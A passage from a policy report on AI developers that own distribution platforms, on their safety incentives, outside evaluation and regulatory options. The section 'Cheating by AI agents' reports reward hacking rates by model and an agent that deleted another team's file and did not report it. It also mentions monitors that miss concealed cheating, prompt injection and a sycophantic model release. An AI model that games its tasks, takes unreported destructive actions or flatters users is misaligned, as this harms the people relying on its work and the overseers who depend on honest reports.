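A company that sells mainly to businesses and the owner of the world's most popular chatbot made similar arrangements within weeks of each other. They may have been responding to the same pressures. Both had recently disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions on real websites, and former employees had publicly criticised their safety practices.

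The value of this access depends on what the evaluators can see. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 might have noticed the flattery. The evaluator would also have needed the A/B test results and the testers' messages to discover that managers had released it because users returned more often. Similarly, Meta plans to automate most of its risk reviews, and an outsider would have to see the product teams' questionnaires to know whether the answers were honest.

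Evaluators also lack a customer's main source of power. A bank can refuse to buy a model if it dislikes the test results, whereas METR can criticise a launch but not stop it. However, a bank mostly cares about its own business and has no reason to publish its findings.

### Cheating by AI agents

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026, compares models more directly. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This cheating, called reward hacking, means getting credit for a task without doing it properly, for instance by tampering with the software that scores the work.

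According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
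| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google owned Search and YouTube when it released both. The gap of about 55 percentage points between them is nearly as wide as the gap between the best and worst models in the test. If owning a platform made developers careless about safety in general, the two models should have scored similarly. The difference must come from something else, such as the way Google trained each model. Flash models are Google's cheaper line, and this one belongs to an earlier generation.

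OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT, also had the best score. Its models cheated less than those of Anthropic, which depends less on its own app. The difference between the two companies' best models could partly be chance, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But there is no sign here that OpenAI's app made its agents less honest.

Developers without large platforms did not always do well either. Publicly downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Nvidia mainly sells chips and has no social network or popular chatbot to protect.

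The test is of limited use here because it measures whether agents do their work honestly, which matters most to businesses that give them jobs. OpenAI now gets just over half its revenue from business customers, so it has a strong commercial reason to fix dishonesty in its agents. It has less reason to fix a problem that businesses never notice, such as a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking. Gray Swan's tests for sycophancy and "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users) would be more relevant to a platform that depends on engagement.

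Rankings also change from one test to another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file the agent reads. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which could create a conflict of interest, although it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested models for cheating without prompting them to cheat. It uses an AI monitor to read the full record of what each model thought and did. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute treats its results as minimum estimates. If the monitor misses more cheating by models that hide it well, the ranking of the models could also be wrong.

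### What a fair comparison would need

Developers that own large platforms differ from other developers in many ways, and any of these differences could affect safety:

- **Leadership.** Musk promoted Grok's image tool himself, and Zuckerberg reportedly complained that safety restrictions made chatbots boring. Either might have done the same at a company without a social network.
- **Revenue.** Advertising rewards a large audience, while business customers pay for reliability. Meta and OpenAI both own popular apps but earn most of their money in different ways.
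- **Age.** xAI was founded in 2023 and had to catch up with established competitors. Google has had decades to hire lawyers and safety staff, and has a reputation to lose.
- **Business customers.** A company that buys a model can demand test results, and the improvements may also benefit people who use the developer's own app.

There are only about seven major developers, too few to separate these influences statistically. All of them also own at least some distribution.

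Comparing the same model on different platforms would remove most of these problems, because the developer and its leader would also be the same. Researchers could send identical requests to Grok on X, to the Grok app and to assistants that other companies have built with Grok, then measure how often each refuses. The outside companies would have written their own instructions and perhaps added filters, but these differences are part of what separate ownership changes.

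Researchers could also follow a developer before and after it acquires a platform. They would need a comparison group, because models change quickly for other reasons. Suppose a developer's models answer 10% of harmful requests before it buys a social network and 8% a year later. If the rate for similar developers that bought nothing fell from 10% to 5% over the same year, the buyer improved by 3 percentage points less than they did, and the purchase may be the reason.

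The merger of X and xAI would be a poor test of how owning the platform affects safety practices, since Musk already ran both companies. Vibes, Meta's AI video feed, might be a better one. If Meta replaces the outside models behind the feed with its own, researchers could check whether it labels more or fewer videos, removes them faster or allows more harmful requests. They would have to start measuring before the change and account for any new rules Meta introduced at the same time.

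Outsiders can measure refusals, labels and removal times, but not how long a company tested a feature before release or how often a tester's objection delayed a launch. Evaluators with access like METR's could record testing times and delays in the same way at several companies, with separate figures for features in a developer's own apps and for models it sells to others.

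## Regulatory responses and what each would change

Governments can change what an AI developer gains from a risky feature by making the developer pay for harm, requiring it to test, banning particular outputs, restricting designs that hold people's attention, or weakening its control over distribution. Some of these rules apply to whoever trains the model and others to whoever runs the platform, so their effects depend partly on whether one company does both.

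### Who is liable for what a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American websites a strong defence against lawsuits over their users' posts. A court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta.

This defence probably doesn't cover a post Grok writes, because it applies only to other people's material, and the company behind a chatbot has at least helped to create what the chatbot writes. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, takes this view, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026).

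Owning the model therefore exposes a platform to more lawsuits. A social network that displayed answers from another firm's chatbot could argue that the other firm provided them. SpaceX can't say that about Grok. It could still argue that the user supplied the content by asking for it, or that the model only rearranges what people have written online. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* calls the law unclear. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought Section 230 "almost certainly" did not cover AI-generated content, and noted that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, had not used it as a defence in a lawsuit.

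Whether content comes from third parties or from the company's own model also matters in lawsuits about engagement. After a Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230. It argued that she was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Meta would find that argument much harder to make about a companion character whose messages all came from its own model.

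Section 230 may also be getting weaker for ordinary posts. According to Techdirt's critical commentary *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated it in August 2026 as a defence against liability and not as immunity from being sued. A company might then have to pay its lawyers for much longer before winning a case.

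A Munich court has already treated AI answers as publishing. After Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams, the court issued a temporary injunction because it considered an Overview Google's own content, Techdirt reported in July.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to extend Section 230 to AI output. ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) warns that a flood of lawsuits would stifle innovation and hurt consumers. But even if a developer can't use the Section 230 defence, plaintiffs must still prove their underlying claims, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains.

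Holding an AI developer liable for harm can be difficult. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In California, women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations have brought a proposed class action, and a judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Their claim is more direct because Grok made the images.

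### Character.AI and the limits of liability

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, accusing the company of showing children sexual content or encouraging self-harm.

Garcia's suit relied partly on product liability, the law that lets people sue over a dangerous design or a missing warning. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the app had caused her son's death.

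The lawsuits seem to have changed Character.ai's behaviour, even though this meant giving up some engagement. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN story, reports that the company added links to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with between $50 million and $100 million in assets. Lawsuits contributed, but the company had also spent more on computing in 2025 than it earned. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media found in a declaration by the chief executive. Computing cost $10 million a month that year, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. To save money, the company had begun adapting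 openly available models instead of training its own. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026, so it might well have failed even without the lawsuits.

The bankruptcy nevertheless illustrates a weakness of liability, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a feature has a 10% chance of causing $500 million in harm, and removing it would cost the company $20 million. The expected harm is $50 million, so a company that could pay in full would remove the feature. A company with $75 million in assets can lose only $75 million, which makes its expected loss $7.5 million, and it would do better to keep the feature. (Character.AI had not yet listed its liabilities when it filed, so these figures are not an estimate of the claims against it.)

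In a bankruptcy sale, the buyer can often take over a company's assets without its debts. Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs to buy its platform, brand and models, with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney to license some of its intellectual property for $20 million (Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The cash part of the Smirks and Pangs bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The families may therefore have no claim on what the new owner earns from the same chatbots.

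State attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Jones argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026) that the court should pause the sale until it knew whether Character.AI had built its models on data it had no right to use. The company says the buyer will not get the accounts of users under 18. The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

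Governments could reduce the judgment-proof problem by requiring insurance or by letting victims sue a richer partner. Garcia also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. The problem is smaller for companies that own major platforms. SpaceX's purchase of xAI put a much larger company's assets behind Grok. Liability should influence a company of that size more than it influences a start-up that is running out of money.

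### Should the developer or the operator pay?

When separate firms are involved, courts also have to decide which one pays. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study an operator, such as a doctor or engineer, who uses AI advice to decide whether to do something risky. The operator can pay to check the advice, and the developer can pay to make the AI more reliable, but the operator can't see how much the developer has done.

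If the operator is liable for harm to others, it checks the AI's advice whenever checking is worth the cost. But the developer then earns nothing from work that customers can't see, so it doesn't do any. If the developer is liable, it makes the AI more reliable, but the operator has less reason to check.

In one of the paper's examples, a project is worth 4 to the operator and has a 30% chance of being harmful. A harmful project costs other people 20 and damages the operator's reputation by 4. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of the AI's hallucinations. With these values, an operator that isn't liable never checks, while a liable one checks favourable advice when the AI is between about 14% and 89% reliable. The liable operator ignores favourable advice from a less reliable AI and follows it without checking if the AI is more reliable.

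A liable developer's incentive to improve reliability also depends on whether the operator checks. Raising reliability by ten percentage points saves the developer 0.3 in expected damages when the operator doesn't check, but would save only 0.06 if the operator did, because checking would already prevent most of the harm.

Operator liability gives the better overall result for an AI that starts out between 14% and roughly 65% reliable, because checking is worth more than the developer's improvements. Above that range, developer liability is better. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. They also show that operator liability would give both sides the right incentives if everyone could see how reliable the AI was, because the developer could then charge more for better work. This supports publishing independent test results.

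The operator here is a professional who wants to avoid harm, so the results don't apply directly to a social network. When one company owns both the model and the platform, the practical choice is between holding that company liable and holding the user liable. X says users should face the consequences of asking Grok for illegal images. But telling users to check the output doesn't help if they want the harmful image. In such cases, making the developer liable too has little downside.

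### Duties to assess and test

A duty to test applies earlier than liability, which usually comes after the harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.

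These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

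The powers matter most where a developer uses its own platform, because no outside buyer can demand test results there. They are less useful against everyday harms. A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists four systemic risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could include some of the ways a chatbot keeps people talking, but a model could pass assessments for all four risks and still edit photos of strangers to make them appear undressed. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

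Platform law covers more of these everyday harms, through the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of very large platforms. Those platforms must also pay for an independent audit each year. According to the AI Act's preamble, the DSA's risk process applies to any AI model built into such a platform, and the Commission should presume that the platform has met the corresponding AI Act duties unless the model creates significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover.

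If a regulator accepts a platform's risk reports as evidence about its AI model, the company doesn't have to do the same work twice, but this depends on the quality of the platform's assessment. X reportedly left Grok out of its annual risk reports, so a regulator would learn nothing about the model from them.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the DSA suits generative AI better than the AI Act does. In Abiri's view, chatbots belong with search engines and social networks, and rules about measurable risks don't address business models that put engagement ahead of accuracy. However, the DSA's strictest duties apply to large online platforms, where people share content with the public, and large search engines. A private chat app doesn't clearly fit either category, even if it has more users than many social networks.

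Britain has a similar gap, so Ofcom could investigate X but not the standalone Grok service. Common ownership can make this worse, because the company can move a feature from the covered service to the uncovered one. The AI Act simplifies supervision in one respect when the same company develops a model and the system built on it. The Commission's AI Office can then supervise both, whereas national authorities generally supervise systems that other companies build.

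Rules on platforms alone can also backfire when the developer is a separate firm. In Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model, a weak standard for the finished product lets the developer leave safety work to the platform. For example, if a law required a social network to filter out sexual images made by an image generator it had licensed, the generator's developer might put less effort into its own filters.

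In theory, setting standards for both the developer and the platform stops the developer from leaving a harm to the platform, but only if both standards address that harm. The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act (DSA) would need to overlap in this way. If the AI Act requires a developer to test its models for bioweapons risks while the DSA requires a platform to remove sexual images, the developer can still leave the sexual images to the platform.

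Companies write most of the required assessments themselves, and a report may change nothing if managers have already decided to launch. The Commission can run its own evaluations, which partly addresses this problem. But it can examine only a few models and features, and it may be too slow for products that spread as quickly as xAI's image tool, which became popular within days.

### Bans and removal duties

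A ban leaves less room for judgement. The EU banned AI "nudification" apps, which generate intimate pictures of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026 (the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Prohibited practices carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

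Minnesota introduced a similar state ban on 1 August. It applies to apps and websites that let people generate non-consensual sexualised imagery, with fines of $500,000 per offence, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. xAI challenged the law with support from the US Justice Department, but Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September (Raw Story, *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law*, 2026).

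These bans apply before anyone posts a picture, so they cover private images that never appear on a social network. They give a developer a reason to fix the model or its filters, whether or not it owns the platform where the picture would appear.

These rules are harder to apply to general image tools than to apps made only for undressing people. A tool that refuses every request involving a body would frustrate doctors, artists and people shopping for swimwear. In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, the filters blocked nearly all the unsafe sexual videos that used a person's likeness and very few harmless ones, which suggests that a developer can avoid such broad refusals. A regulator could reasonably ask other developers to come close to those results, while recognising that no filter will catch everything.

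The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, mainly regulates publication. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty.

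This would have been slow protection against Grok. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during the surge. At that rate, it would have posted another 400,000 in the two days X would have had to remove one. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual acts, which would exclude many pictures of women in bikinis. And it doesn't require a developer to stop its model from making another version of an image that a platform has removed.

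Civil liberties groups worry that platforms will delete lawful material, because checking each request costs money and the Act protects platforms that remove images in good faith. This concern is serious for journalism and consensual adult content, but less so for pictures from the platform's own model, because deleting one doesn't suppress work that someone made by hand. The owner could also stop the model from producing copies of those pictures, which would help the victim more than repeated removal requests.

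### Limits on engagement design

Several American states have started to regulate chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

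New York has required a similar procedure for handling suicide risk since November 2025, along with regular reminders to users of any age that they are talking to a machine. Its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

A reminder every three hours is a weak limit. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every night may never see one. The laws also let companies train a model for warmth or measure success by how many users come back each day. California's reporting rule could be more useful. From July 2027, companies must report how often they referred users to crisis services, which would show whether they are looking for people in distress.

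Industry-wide rules have an advantage over voluntary restraint because users have less reason to leave a company when its competitors must make the same change. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, users moved some of their time to competing sites, and OpenAI worried about competitors when users found its safer model cold. Under a shared rule, each company would lose less engagement by making its product safer, which would reduce e in the earlier economic game.

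These laws place the duties on the company that offers the chatbot. A separate developer that supplies the model has no equivalent duty, so Laufer and colleagues' warning about weak downstream rules applies here too.

The main objection to these laws is that they restrict lonely adults who may benefit from talking to a chatbot, and that protecting children requires checking everyone's age. But California's strictest rules apply only to users the company knows are minors, and a reminder doesn't stop an adult from continuing. A ban on emotional conversation would need much better evidence.

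The FTC has tried to collect some of that evidence. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop characters, and how they test companion chatbots before and after release. It issued the orders under its power to study industries without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders don't require companies to change their products, though the FTC can use what it learns in later cases.

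Snap is especially useful to include because its chatbot has relied on models from OpenAI and Google. The FTC could compare Snap's tests with those of companies that run their own models. Publishing the results could help show whether ownership affects testing.

### Opening up distribution

Competition rules try to make it easier for users and business customers to leave. Corrigan lists open distribution channels as one of three goals for American AI policy. Rules may need to protect both rival assistants' access to a platform and rival apps' access to a model.

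The EU's orders on WhatsApp and Android protect access to platforms. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) would protect access to models by forbidding developers to discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar customers, including their own apps. The proposal comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which develops policies to limit private economic power. It borrows from net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike.

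The main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on Anthropic's Claude by default. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. Anthropic's executives said they didn't want to help their main competitor, but Anthropic also sold its own coding tool.

The proposal would let developers refuse customers for legitimate reasons, such as links to terrorism. It could also affect safety. If OpenAI allowed erotic conversations in ChatGPT but not in other companies' apps, those companies might call this unfair discrimination. OpenAI would then have to justify the difference or apply the same rule to itself. But fear of such complaints could make a developer slower to cut off a careless customer.

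The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group that generally opposes expanding competition regulation, argues in *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* that building AI into existing services can improve them and save users effort, and that existing competition law can deal with abuses. It cites the success of OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that large platforms can't simply extend their power into AI. It also argues that early rules could protect today's business models from better ones.

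Figures in the Vanderbilt paper partly support ICLE's position. OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40%. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a temporary leader can do lasting damage to companies that depend on it. Windsurf's experience makes that plausible, though Windsurf had other models to turn to.

But ICLE's evidence is mainly about models. ICLE notes that one person gains little when others use the same model, whereas WhatsApp is valuable because people's friends are on it. The case for access to dominant platforms is therefore stronger than the case for access to any particular model.

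The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that control designated platform services such as search engines and operating systems. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products more favourably than competitors' products, and they need users' consent to combine personal data from different services. The Commission has already used the DMA to act against Google Search and to open Android to other companies' AI.

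ICLE points out that the DMA treats similar products differently. An assistant inside a designated search engine has to follow the DMA's rules, but a standalone chatbot might not have to, however popular it becomes. The law lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, so the Commission might be able to close this gap without a new law.

Access rules could improve safety if people left assistants that treated them badly. But the rules could also force a platform to carry a rival's chatbot, which the platform can't retrain. Regulators can limit that risk by letting the platform impose safety conditions, such as age checks, as long as its own assistant meets them too.

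However, more competition doesn't always improve quality. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two firms that adapt the same developer's AI for their customers. Stronger price competition reduces what the firms earn from each improvement, so they may invest less. In this model, stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers. The paper doesn't study safety, but it suggests that regulators should make test results easy to compare as well as open up the market.

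### Splitting the model from the platform

Structural separation would go further. It would forbid a company to own both the model and the platform, or require it to run them as separate businesses. This remains a proposal for AI. In 2025, a US judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and nobody has ordered SpaceX to separate Grok from X.

Governments have required this kind of separation in other industries. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) discusses American rules that kept railways out of businesses whose goods they carried. Corrigan describes a 1956 settlement that barred the telephone company AT&T from industries outside telecommunications and made it license its patents for free. AT&T had invented an answering machine but held it back for fear of hurting its telephone business. Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications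 rose by 15% after the company had to share more than 7,800 patents. That suggests sharing technology can increase innovation, but it doesn't show what separation alone would have achieved.

A developer separated from its social network would no longer lose advertising revenue when a safer model reduced the time people spent there. It might therefore keep safeguards that a platform owner would remove. But each firm would again receive only part of the benefit from safety work, so both might do too little of it.

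In the earlier game, splitting the company improves safety only when safety greatly reduces engagement. Making that loss smaller would improve safety more. If an industry-wide rule cut the engagement lost per unit of safety from 6 to 2, a single owner would raise safety from 4 units to 8, and separate firms would raise it from 2.5 to 4. These numbers depend on the game's assumptions, but they are a reason for regulators to try limits on engagement before breaking companies up.

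Separation might not remove the pressure for engagement, because developers that charge by volume still earn more from longer conversations. Regulators would also have to decide which parts of a product count as the model. Separating Grok from X is easy to imagine, but ChatGPT is little more than a model with an interface, so the app's new owner would have to buy almost everything it sells from the developer.

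A regulator could combine separation with safety standards for both firms, which would reduce the underinvestment. But the regulator would need to measure safety well enough to enforce those standards, and if it could do that, it could also apply them to a single owner.

| Instrument | Content moderation | Engagement | Safety testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Makes harmful output more expensive, especially a company's own | Can make addictive design expensive, if victims can prove harm | Rewards tests that prevent claims; weak for firms with few assets |
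| AI Act and DSA duties | DSA covers illegal content and platform design | DSA covers some harms; AI Act covers serious manipulation | Direct duty to test powerful models and assess large platforms |
| Nudification bans | Prevent images before publication | Remove one source of attention | Require filters that work |
| Take It Down Act | Requires removal within 48 hours | Little effect | No direct duty |
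| Companion-chatbot laws | Restrict some sexual and suicide-related output | Require reminders, mostly for minors | Require suicide procedures but little testing |
| FTC inquiry | No direct duty | Asks how companies profit from use | Asks what companies test |
| Access and neutrality rules | Let users leave badly moderated services | May increase competition for attention | Help if customers can compare results |
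| Structural separation | Splits control between two firms | Protects the developer only if its income doesn't depend on use | Restores an outside buyer but divides the reward for testing |
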